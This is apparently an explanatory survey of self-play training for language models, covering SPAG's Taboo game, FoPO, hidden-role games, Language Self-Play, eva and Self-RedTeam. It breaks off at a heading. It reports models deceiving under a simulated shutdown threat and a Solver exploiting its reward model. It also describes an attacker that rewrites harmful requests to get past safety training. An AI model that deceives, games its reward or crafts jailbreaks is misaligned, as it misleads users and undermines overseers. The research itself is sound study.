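Cheng and colleagues worked with LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, two open models from 2023. Neither model followed the game's rules reliably, so they first had GPT-4 play against itself, one game for each of 30,000 common English words. They then fine-tuned each model on the winner's moves from these games, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

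#### Playing both sides

Next, the researchers froze a copy of the fine-tuned model and had it play against itself. One prompt gave it the attacker's role and the secret word, and another gave it the defender's role and only the conversation. The copy played one game of up to five turns for each of 50,000 words. The words came from a corpus of American English, excluding very common ones such as "the".

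The game is zero-sum. The winner receives a total reward of 1 and the loser −1, and a tie gives both players 0. Cheng and colleagues divide the winner's total among its moves, giving each move 0.8 times the reward of the next one, because later moves usually affect the result more. In a three-turn game, the winner's moves would receive about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. The formula printed in the paper gives smaller totals, but in the same proportions. In a one-turn game, a single move receives the whole reward, so the scheme favours quick wins.

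Cheng and colleagues assume that two copies of the same model have equal chances of winning, whatever the position. They therefore use each move's reward directly as its advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces the move. As a result, a careless move receives credit if its player goes on to win. A more elaborate method would estimate whether each move improved the player's chances.

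#### The loss

All the games are played before the model's weights change, because generating whole conversations during training would be slow. Training on such stored games is called offline learning. For the games the attacker won, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attack}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(u_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(u_t\mid s_t)}\,A_t \;-\; \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\big]\right]$$

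Here $u_t$ is the attacker's move at turn $t$, $s_t$ is the attacker's prompt and the conversation so far, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The frozen copy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ played the games, and dividing by its probabilities corrects for moves that the model in training would choose more or less often. The KL penalty, with strength $\beta_2 = 0.2$, uses the same copy as its reference.

A matching loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{defend}}$ covers the defender's moves in the games it won. The complete objective adds ordinary fine-tuning:

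$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPAG}} = \tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attack}} + \tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{defend}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last term, with $\alpha=0.5$, trains the model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers produced with GPT-3. This is meant to keep the model from losing general language ability while it learns the game. After one pass through the data, the trained model replaces the frozen copy and plays a new set of games. Cheng and colleagues ran three such rounds.

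#### Why the losing moves were dropped

In the original zero-sum objective, the loser's moves have negative advantages, so training makes them less likely. Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages could make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability, so they kept only the winner's moves and discarded ties.

They do not explain the damage. One possible reason is that making one sentence less likely can make worse ones more likely, as in SPIN. Most losing moves in Taboo are also good English. A defender that says "I would drive over the bridge" has given a sensible answer, and training against such answers could make the model worse at conversation.

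With these moves dropped, a defender that inadvertently says the word receives no direct signal that this was a mistake. The remaining training is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own winning moves, weighted by reward. At the start of a round, when the model and its frozen copy are identical, the two methods have the same gradients apart from that weighting.

### How much of the gain came from self-play

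Cheng and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, and on seven tests of reasoning and reading. The table gives the geometric mean of the eight scores, so the same percentage change in any score has the same effect on the mean.

| | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Alpaca only, best of three passes | 50.82 | 53.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
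| Imitation, then Alpaca | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| SPAG, round 1 | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| SPAG, round 2 | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| SPAG, round 3 | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The total gains were 3.4 points for LLaMA and 2.5 for Baichuan. The strongest control is the model trained on GPT-4's games and then on Alpaca, because SPAG used both of these sources too. Three rounds of self-play added about 1.4 points for LLaMA and 1.0 for Baichuan over this control, or roughly two-fifths of the total gain.

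Even that lead may overstate the effect of the game, because every round of SPAG included further training on Alpaca. After one round, the lead over the control was only 0.5 points for LLaMA and 0.3 for Baichuan.

Still, the improvement was broad. By round 3, LLaMA beat the control on all eight tests, and Baichuan beat it on seven. Both models gained most on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading comprehension, and ARC-Challenge. Their overall scores also rose in every round, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise. But the paper gives no error margins, and individual scores could change a lot. LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 45.80 to 35.17 after one pass over Alpaca, then recovered to 45.87 after three.

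Baichuan's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 59.00 before training to 58.37 after imitation and 57.75 after the third round of self-play. Cheng and colleagues consider this decline acceptable given the gains in reasoning.

#### Playing the game itself

The models also became better players. Cheng and colleagues had them play GPT-4 with 168 everyday words, playing each role once per word, and counted a tie as half a win. The models' win rate rose with each round of training. When the SPAG models played one another, the later ones were better defenders. Games and replies became shorter over training, as expected from a reward that favours quick wins. The win rates exclude games in which a player broke the rules, so they do not measure how reliably the models followed the rules.

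#### What came from stronger models

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which presents a scheme without a special game, objects that SPAG must first be fine-tuned on recorded games from a model such as GPT-4. The objection is fair, since AlphaGo Zero began without recorded games. But SPAG may not need all 30,000 games, because Cheng and colleagues found that imitating more than about 5,000 improved reasoning little further.

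They nevertheless describe their results as a step towards an "AlphaGo Zero moment" for language models, in which self-play on a language task quickly produces superhuman ability. A gain of about one point from three rounds is weak evidence for this, but it does show that a game with no reward model and no human labels for its outcomes can improve scores on unrelated tests.

### Does the game need an opponent?

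Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two guessing games in which the players do not compete. In 20 Questions, one player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. In Guess My City, the player must identify a city and can also ask open questions. Both produced worse results than Adversarial Taboo:

| | After imitation | After one round of self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 46.43 | 47.79 |
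| Guess My City | 49.46 | 48.78 |
| Adversarial Taboo | 50.22 | 51.69 |

After self-play on either guessing game, the model scored below the 49.17 it had scored before any training. Cheng and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that competition improves reasoning.

But the games differ in other ways. Adversarial Taboo used target words from a large vocabulary, while Guess My City is only about cities, which the researchers suggest may explain its poor result. The guessing games also had 10,000 self-play games each, while Taboo had 50,000, one for each word on its list. And self-play did help in 20 Questions, where it raised the MMLU score by 1.4 points after imitation had lowered it by nearly nine. A fair test of competition would keep the words and the amount of data the same and change only the players' incentives.

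### Foresight Optimization: anticipating the opponent's next lesson

In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, on the game. They assembled 32,000 Taboo dialogues, of which 23,000 were GPT-4's games from the SPAG project. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the other 9,000 through self-play. Llama and Qwen trained first on these dialogues and then on the results of their own games.

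In ordinary self-play training, each player improves against the opponent as it is now. Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO) also takes into account how the opponent will change when it learns from the same game. Let $J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the first player's expected reward when the players have weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let $J_2$ be the second player's. The first player aims to maximise its reward after the opponent's next update:

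$$J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}J_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

For a small update, this is approximately

$$J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}J_1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}J_2$$

In a zero-sum game, $J_2=-J_1$, so the added term becomes $-\eta\,\|\nabla_{\theta_2}J_1\|^2$. It penalises strategies that the opponent could quickly learn to beat. For example, an attacker that always asks for a definition may win at first, but the defender will soon learn to recognise the question. FoPO approximates this correction to reduce computation, but training still takes about three times as long as with PPO. In practice, both players share one set of weights, as in SPAG.

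#### Results on other games

In Taboo, FoPO models won more games than models trained with other methods, both as attackers and as defenders. To test whether the training transferred to other games, Wang and colleagues used seven tasks from γ-Bench, a set of game-theory games that includes dividing money and bidding in an auction. Each score is an average over five runs.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
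|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on Taboo dialogues | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Then self-play with PPO | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| Then self-play with GRPO | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Then self-play with FoPO | 59.1 | 61.7 |

GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares several attempts at the same task. The first row gives the mean of the seven task scores because the averages printed for the untrained models do not match those scores. For Qwen3-14B, the printed average of 51.49 makes fine-tuning on the dialogues look like a gain of 6.5 points, but the actual gain was 0.3.

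Self-play with PPO, the nearest equivalent to SPAG, raised the fine-tuned Llama's average score by 0.2 points and the fine-tuned Qwen's by 1.9, while self-play with FoPO raised them by 2.7 and 3.6. More imitation is unlikely to explain these gains, since further training on Taboo dialogues with worked examples in the prompt lowered both averages. The improvement was uneven across tasks. Fine-tuning on Taboo raised Llama's score in a game about sharing a restaurant bill from 69.6 to 95.4, but lowered its auction score from 28.9 to 18.0.

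Wang and colleagues also trained models on a cooperative game, in which a speaker reveals one feature of an object at a time and a listener works out which object it is. Training on this game with FoPO gave averages of 59.3 for Llama and 62.0 for Qwen, slightly above the results from Taboo. Training on both games gave the best results, 60.1 and 64.3. A language game therefore probably doesn't have to be adversarial to be useful, and anticipating another player's reasoning may matter more.

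γ-Bench consists of games, so this experiment does not repeat SPAG's test of general reasoning on newer models.

### How far skill at language games transfers

Other researchers have trained models on wider collections of games. *Playpen* (2025) presents an environment for training on dialogue games, including Taboo according to *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing that game. *Playpen* compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and finds that GRPO trains most stably and generalises best to unseen games. It also reports some improvement on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

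He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, using games with hidden roles, such as Werewolves, in which most players try to identify a hidden opponent before it wins. As in SPAG, the rules decide the result, and the models first imitated winning moves by stronger models. Qwen3-4B then trained by reinforcement learning on three games, mainly playing one seat beside frozen teammates against Gemma-3-27B. The table shows its win rate against Gemma on these games and on three it had never played.

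| | Trained games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation taught the model to play the games it had seen. Reinforcement learning also helped on new games, but this transfer was fragile. When He and colleagues repeated the run, performance on the trained games was almost the same, but the win rate on new games reached 51.4% early in training and then fell to 38.1%, no better than before training. Long training made the model's messages formulaic and its habits rigid.

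Self-play, with one model controlling both teams, raised the win rate on the trained games from 56.7% to 68.6% in 40 steps, although the model had never faced Gemma during training. But over longer runs, training a single seat was more stable and carried over better to new games.

A win or a loss carries very little information about a long conversation, which is part of the difficulty. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) finds that training on final results alone does not reliably teach models to deduce hidden roles, and calls the signal sparse and noisy. *STRATAGEM* (2026) adds that a final result cannot distinguish reasoning that will be useful elsewhere from a trick that works only in one game. Its method gives extra reward to abstract reasoning that does not depend on the game, and it reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning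 and code. However, the reward no longer comes from the rules alone, so the method loses the original attraction of such games.

### Does the game teach deception?

SPAG's main limitation for alignment is that its eight benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not honesty or harmlessness. Cheng and colleagues write that it is unclear whether their models learned to cheat or bluff to win, and they urge developers to check such models thoroughly.

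The concern arises because the attacker is rewarded for hiding its purpose and leading the other player to say something it would have avoided if it had understood. The same weights play both roles and would also serve as the assistant, so a habit of doing this could appear in conversations with users. Yao and colleagues expected the attacker's skill at subtly guiding a conversation to be useful in therapy, education and advertising, and the defender's skill to help chatbots resist malicious users.

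Yao and colleagues ran 50 games in which people talked to a simple attacking program without knowing they were playing a game. The program got them to say the target word 60% of the time. In another 50 games, people who knew the rules still said it 46% of the time. Some of these wins may be due to chance, because the targets were common nouns and the program chose messages likely to prompt those words.

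The sample games from SPAG look less sinister. The attackers mostly ask something close to a quiz question, such as which property keeps a moving ball going in the same direction, and the defender answers "momentum". The attackers conceal the target word, as the rules require, but they don't need to make false statements. These few games can't establish how the models behave in general, but they show that a model can win at Taboo without lying.

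Research on other kinds of training gives some reason for caution. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on wrong answers in narrow fields made them dishonest more broadly. This result may not apply to Taboo, since a winning move is not a wrong answer, but it shows that the effects of narrow training can spread. Models can also deceive in a word game without being trained on one. In *Lying to Win* (2026), a simulated threat of shutdown during 20 Questions increased deception by 42% for Qwen-3-235B and 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while GPT-4o remained truthful.

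The hidden-role games offer more direct evidence about what such training teaches, because one side has to conceal its identity and the other has to find it out. He and colleagues report Qwen3-4B's win rate on each side, over all six games:

| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from Gemma, the training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding from Qwen3.8-27B, a new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |
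| Finding the hidden player, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden player, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding hidden players whichever opponent it faced, but better at hiding only from the opponent it had trained against. This suggests that it had learned Gemma's weaknesses rather than how to hide in general. By contrast, imitating the winning moves of stronger models raised the hiding side's win rate against the new opponent from 26.7% to 37.5%. He and colleagues observed that trained models shared private information more openly and checked other players' claims against public evidence.

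These results come from different games and a different form of training, so they cannot settle the question for Taboo. Winning more games as the hidden player also doesn't show that a model would deceive a user. A better test would give the trained model an ordinary assistant's job and a reason to conceal something unwelcome, as in AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues that He and colleagues use in their evaluations. For SPAG, such a test would need to compare the model before self-play, after self-play, and after imitation alone, since the model may have picked up the attacker's habits from GPT-4.

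## Language Self-Play and eva: an opponent that writes the prompts

In Language Self-Play (LSP), one player, the Challenger, writes a request of the kind a user might type, and the other, the Solver, answers it. A reward model scores the answer, and the Challenger gains when the score is low. The game therefore produces the prompts as well as the answers, and the prompts should get harder as the Solver improves. Unlike SPAG, LSP needs no word game, list of target words or recorded games from GPT-4. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a small Llama model in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. An earlier Google DeepMind method, eva, also let a model rewrite its own training prompts, but it started from prompts written mostly by people and chose them by a different rule.

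### One model in two roles

In LSP, a single model with weights $\theta$ plays both sides. As Solver it sees only the request $q$ and writes an answer $a$. As Challenger it sees instructions to write one input for a language task, which can be easy, hard or "simply noisy" and should stress-test whoever answers it. With $R(q,a)$ for the reward model's score, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_{\mathrm{Ch}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\mathrm{Sol}}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(q,a)\big]$$

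At each step the Challenger writes $N$ requests, and the Solver writes $G$ answers to each. The average score of the answers to request $q_i$ measures how easy it was:

$$V(q_i) = \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(q_i,a_i^j)$$

Both players' advantages follow from these averages, where $\bar V$ is the mean of $V(q_i)$ over all $N$ requests:

$$A_{\mathrm{Sol}}(q_i,a_i^j) = R(q_i,a_i^j) - V(q_i), \qquad A_{\mathrm{Ch}}(q_i) = \bar V - V(q_i)$$

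Training makes an answer more likely if it scored higher than the other answers to the same prompt. It makes a prompt more likely if its answers scored lower than the answers to other prompts. This applies GRPO's group comparison to both answers and prompts.

The Solver's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Sol}} = -\frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i,j}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^j\mid q_i)}{\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(a_i^j\mid q_i)]}\,A_{\mathrm{Sol}}(q_i,a_i^j) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^j\mid q_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^j\mid q_i)}\right]$$

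The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the program to treat the denominator as a constant. The fraction then equals 1, but its gradient still points towards a higher probability for the answer. The second term is the KL penalty, with the starting model as the reference. (Differentiated exactly as printed, this term would average out to zero, so the code presumably uses one of the usual estimators.) The Challenger's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Ch}}$ has the same form, with requests in place of answers. A single update then changes the shared weights to reduce both losses:

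$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Sol}} + \alpha_{\mathrm{Ch}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Ch}}$$

Kuba and colleagues call this version LSP-Zero, because the game is zero-sum.

### Why a hostile prompt writer drifts

The lowest scores go to requests that nobody can answer well. In a hypothetical example, the Challenger writes four requests, the Solver answers each four times, and the reward model scores each answer between 0 and 1.

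| Request | Scores | Average | Challenger's advantage | Best score minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.55 | 0 |
| Plan a week of cheap meals for a kidney patient | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.7 |
| Build a deep-sea submarine from one scuba tank | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.25 | 0 |
| A string of random words | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.35 | 0 |

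The Solver can learn only from the meal plan request. Its four answers to that request have advantages of +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so training favours the better ones. For the other three requests, every advantage is zero. Yet the Challenger learns to write fewer meal plan requests and more random words. If the Solver's average on meal plans then rises to 0.7, the Challenger's advantage for that request falls further, to −0.2. The Challenger therefore moves away from whatever the Solver is learning. This would be a useful curriculum if there were always a harder request the Solver could learn from, but the Solver scores even lower on unanswerable requests, so the Challenger is rewarded more for writing those.

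Choosing requests by the last column avoids the problem. The gap between the best and worst answers is zero for the trivial question and for both hopeless ones, which leaves the meal plan. (In red teaming, by contrast, a prompt that makes the defender fail every time is a valuable find.)

The KL penalty is a partial defence. According to Kuba and colleagues, it keeps the Challenger from producing adversarial text with no meaning. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=0.1$, a request whose average score is 0.4 lower than another's becomes about 55 times more likely relative to it. Random words therefore remain rare if the starting model writes them a million times less often than meal plans. The penalty may be less effective against impossible requests in good English. The submarine request scores 0.3 below the meal plan, which makes it about 20 times more likely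 relative to the meal plan, and a fluent model may well write such requests often enough for that increase to matter.

The paper's sample prompts fit this pattern, although three examples can't establish a trend. After 500 training steps, the Challenger wrote a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones in project work. After 1,000, it wrote a request for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it wrote a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The Solver's response described the submarine as "highly challenging, if not impossible" but still included a design. The design gave the water pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level. The correct figure is about 11 times.

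### The self-reward

In some runs, the game degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". The failure it describes was in the Solver, which learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful, when trained with an older OpenAssistant reward model. This is ordinary exploitation of a fixed reward model.

To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues had the starting model grade each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria. Two concern the request, such as whether the task is clear and specific, and the other five concern the answer. The total, $R_Q$, goes to both players. The Solver now receives $R+R_Q$, and the Challenger receives

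$$-V(q_i) + V_Q(q_i)$$

where $V_Q$ is the average quality grade for that request. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players gain from a sensible exchange. This is the full version of LSP, and Kuba and colleagues found that they could train with it "effectively, indefinitely".

In the example, suppose the quality grades, rescaled to between 0 and 1, average 1.0 for the capital, 0.8 for the meal plan, 0.6 for the submarine and 0.1 for the random words. The Challenger's rewards are then 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0. Random words no longer earn a reward, but the submarine now earns the highest one, because the request is clear and the answer may be well organised. More generally, the Challenger earns most when the starting model grades an exchange highly and the reward model gives it a low score. A hard but solvable request can produce that disagreement, as can a scoring error by either model.

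### What Language Self-Play gained

The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B. For comparison, Kuba and colleagues trained the same base model by GRPO on Alpaca, the instruction set SPAG had also used. They call this the data-based method, but GPT-3 produced most of Alpaca's instructions, so the experiment does not compare self-play with training on human prompts. In a second experiment, they applied self-play to the model already trained by GRPO on Alpaca. GPT-4o judged the models' responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The table shows how often each model won against the original Llama.

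| | Starting from the base model | Starting from the GRPO model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Alpaca | 40.9% | |
| No self-play | 33.3% (assumed) | 40.9% |
| LSP-Zero, without the self-reward | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| LSP, with the self-reward | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The 33.3% figure is a convention that assumes a model playing itself wins, ties and loses equally often. The win rates don't separate ties from losses, so 40% shows an improvement only if ties were common. If GPT-4o had declared a tie in 10% of comparisons, the trained model would have lost to the base model in 50%.

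Comparisons between the trained models do not depend on that assumption. In the first experiment, self-play without a prompt dataset came within a point of GRPO on Alpaca, a gap smaller than the sampling error of about 1.7 points on each score. The self-reward made little difference there but mattered more in the second experiment, where LSP gained 2.2 points and LSP-Zero lost 0.9, though these differences are not much larger than sampling error.

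Most of the visible gain was on conversational questions. On AlpacaEval's Vicuna questions, the GRPO model's win rate rose from 28.7% to 36.3% with LSP-Zero and 46.3% with LSP. The set has only 80 questions, so the larger rise amounts to 14 more wins. LSP did worse on the Koala questions, which resemble what people type to chatbots. Kuba and colleagues attribute this to the structured, orderly style of the Challenger's prompts, and name more varied prompts as a goal for future work.

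The ICLR 2026 version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* adds mathematics and coding benchmarks, and its abstract drops the earlier claim that self-play can work better than training on data.

### eva: rewriting the prompts worth learning from

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents eva, a method that calls the prompt writer the creator and, in theory, rewards it for the solver's regret. Regret is the difference between the score of the best possible answer and the score of the solver's answer. It is zero for a trivial prompt, which the solver already answers perfectly, and for an impossible one, because the best possible answer also scores badly.

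Nobody knows the best possible answer, so eva estimates regret from the solver's own attempts. In the main version, the solver writes six answers $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, a reward model scores them, and the prompt's informativeness is the gap between the extremes:

$$\mathrm{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$$

The estimate finds prompts at the edge of the solver's ability, but it also gives a low value to prompts just beyond that edge, which the solver could learn to answer but has not yet answered well.

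In each round, the program randomly draws a quarter of the prompts, favoring more informative ones. A language model rewrites them several times, adding constraints or reasoning steps, making them more specific, or inventing a related prompt. The new training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals. The solver answers these, and its best and worst answers to each prompt form a preference pair for DPO or a similar method. An online version does the same in small batches during training and measures the gap from the average answer instead of the worst.

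Ye and colleagues did not train eva's creator because optimising it directly could make training unstable, and they left a trainable creator to future work. Because the creator is closer to a selection rule with a rewriting prompt than to LSP's Challenger, it is limited in how far it can drift. The published rewriting instructions also limit drift by requiring every new prompt to be reasonable and answerable by people.

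#### The gains in 2024

Ye and colleagues trained gemma-2-9b-it on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, most of them written by people. After one round of ordinary training, they continued with either eva's rewritten prompts or 10,000 new prompts from the same dataset. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users' queries. Before this training, the model scored 41.3%. SPPO, SimPO and ORPO are other methods of training on preferences.

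| | First round | Then eva | Then new, mostly human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

Rewritten prompts did at least as well as new human ones, though each figure has a sampling error of about two points because the test used 500 prompts. The peer-reviewed version, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), reports that the best result put a 9-billion-parameter model above Claude 3 Opus and near Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both were leading models in 2024 and are now several generations old.

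The DPO model gained less from eva on other tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, eva raised its score only from 55.0% to 55.4%, while new human prompts raised it to 55.7%. Its GSM8K score did not improve. With an online method called RLOO, the gain was clearer on both chat benchmarks. Training on 30,000 prompts derived from the original 10,000 reached 62.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 62.7% for training on 60,000 prompts from the dataset. This suggests that eva can greatly reduce the number of human prompts needed, but it doesn't show that a model's prompts are better than people's.

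The DPO baseline trained on new human prompts was also unstable. Over three rounds, it rose from 51.6% to 61.2% with 10,000 new prompts per round, but fell from 53.2% to 46.8% with 20,000. The rewritten prompts gave steady gains at both sizes, which is evidence of eva's robustness, but the baseline's instability makes any single comparison with it hard to trust.

#### Does the choice of prompts matter?

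Ye and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing which prompts to rewrite, but still trained with DPO. The first-round model had scored 51.6% on Arena-Hard.

| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None (chosen uniformly) | 57.5% |
| Lowest average score | 56.7% |
| Highest average score | 58.5% |
| Largest variance in scores | 54.8% |
| Smallest gap between best and worst | 52.3% |
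| Largest gap between best and worst | 60.1% |

Rewriting prompts and training for another round, without any selection, produced about two-thirds of the 8.5-point gain. Selecting prompts by the gap added the other 2.6 points. Favouring prompts with the lowest average score, as LSP-Zero's Challenger reward does, did no better than choosing uniformly. Favouring prompts with the smallest gap, which are either trivial or hopelessly hard, removed almost all of the benefit.

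The result for variance is hard to explain. With six answers, the variance must lie between one-twelfth and one-quarter of the squared gap, so the two rules should mostly favour the same prompts, although the variance rule concentrates the choice on fewer of them. A 5.3-point difference between such similar rules suggests that single runs vary a good deal, so the 2.6-point benefit of selection should be read with caution.

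### Other ways to reward middling difficulty

The same idea is simpler when answers are either right or wrong. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.09 at $p=0.9$. The variance is zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails, so a prompt writer rewarded for variance gains nothing by asking impossible questions.

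Several schemes for reasoning tasks use a version of this. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares two of them. In SQLM, the challenger aims for a solver success rate that is neither too high nor too low. In SPICE, it aims for a particular variance in the solver's responses to questions about a source text, which also supplies the right answers. *R-Zero* (2025) has no answer key and rewards questions that a frozen solver answers differently across repeated attempts. The solver then trains on a filtered set of these questions, with its own majority answer as the label. Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points.

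Answers can disagree even when the solver has nothing to learn. A question about the best city in Europe will divide the answers however capable the solver becomes, so a challenger rewarded for disagreement could learn to write ambiguous questions. eva has a similar weakness. If the reward model scored four answers to a string of random words 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, eva would treat the gap of 0.5 as informative, although it was only noise in the scores. DPO would then train the solver to prefer one meaningless answer to another.

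Pu, Weng and colleagues argue in *Survive or Collapse* that a better reward is only half of the remedy, because the stability of this kind of self-play also depends on a gate that decides which proposed tasks enter training. LSP, as described, has no such gate and trains on every request the Challenger writes. The main version of eva checks the original prompts but not the rewritten ones, so a rewrite that makes a prompt impossible can enter the training set.

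### What stays fixed

Kuba and colleagues' claim that their model sees data only during evaluation is true of the prompts in the first experiment. But the base model had already learned to follow instructions, and Skywork's reward model had learned from preference data that people and AI systems curated together. The choice of reward model mattered a great deal. With the OpenAssistant model, higher rewards did not lead to higher AlpacaEval scores under any of the training methods. Kuba and colleagues accept that, without verifiable answers, the quality of the reward model's judgement limits how good the Solver can become.

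eva likewise keeps its reward model, ArmoRM-8B, fixed throughout, and it needs the starting set of prompts as well. Ye and colleagues warn that, as the solver changes, the rewritten prompts may move outside the range on which the reward model is reliable, and suggest retraining it as the game goes on. A prompt writer makes this problem worse than it was in the generator-discriminator schemes, because the judge now has to score unfamiliar answers to unfamiliar questions. *J-Zero* (2026) takes up the suggestion in its design, with a judge that evolves alongside the challenger and the solver.

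## Self-RedTeam: one model as attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam, which appeared in June 2025, is a game in which one model both writes attacks and answers them. In Language Self-Play, the Challenger earns its highest rewards from requests that nobody can answer well. Safety training mostly avoids this problem because the model can always give a good reply to a harmful request by refusing it. So when an attacker finds a wording that draws out a harmful answer, the defender can learn from it. Self-RedTeam's reported figures changed between versions, and the results here come from the 2026 version.

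### Why a fixed list of attacks goes stale

Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past its safety training. Usually, red-teamers attack a finished model, developers train it to refuse the attacks that worked, and the red-teamers start again. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cat-and-mouse game in which fixes are often partial and new exploits soon appear. Early attacks used hand-written role-play, later ones came from programs that search for effective wordings, and some now spread a request over several turns of conversation.

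A defender that trains on a fixed list of attacks can learn to recognise particular wordings without recognising the harmful purpose behind them. An attacker that trains against a frozen model can settle on the first trick that works, because it keeps working. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* that a fixed attacker becomes obsolete as the defence improves. If both players keep training, a trick stops working once the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another.

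### How the game works

The game starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, from a synthetic dataset called WildJailbreak. Half of each group go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the other half first. It must make harmful requests more complex so that they may get past the defender's safeguards, while keeping them on topic and harmful. It must make harmless requests look suspicious without making them harmful, so that the defender may refuse them by mistake.

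The model receives separate instructions for each role. In both roles, it first writes reasoning that the other player never sees, then writes a prompt as the attacker or a reply as the defender. In one sample game, the attacker turned a vague request about exploiting people in need into a specific request for a recruitment scam. The defender noted in its hidden reasoning that employers do not ask applicants to invest money, and it replied with the warning signs of fraud. In another sample, the attacker rewrote a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge to ask which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the Cambodian civil war. The new question is still harmless but contains a false premise, so the rewriting doesn't always preserve what the user wanted to know.

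WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, acts as the judge. It labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For this part of the reward, the attacker receives the negative of the defender's score.

Self-RedTeam also uses two rewards that are not zero-sum. Both players are rewarded for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker is rewarded for not changing whether the original request is harmful. Without the second reward, the attacker could turn a harmless request into a harmful one and be rewarded when the defender correctly refused it.

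#### The online update

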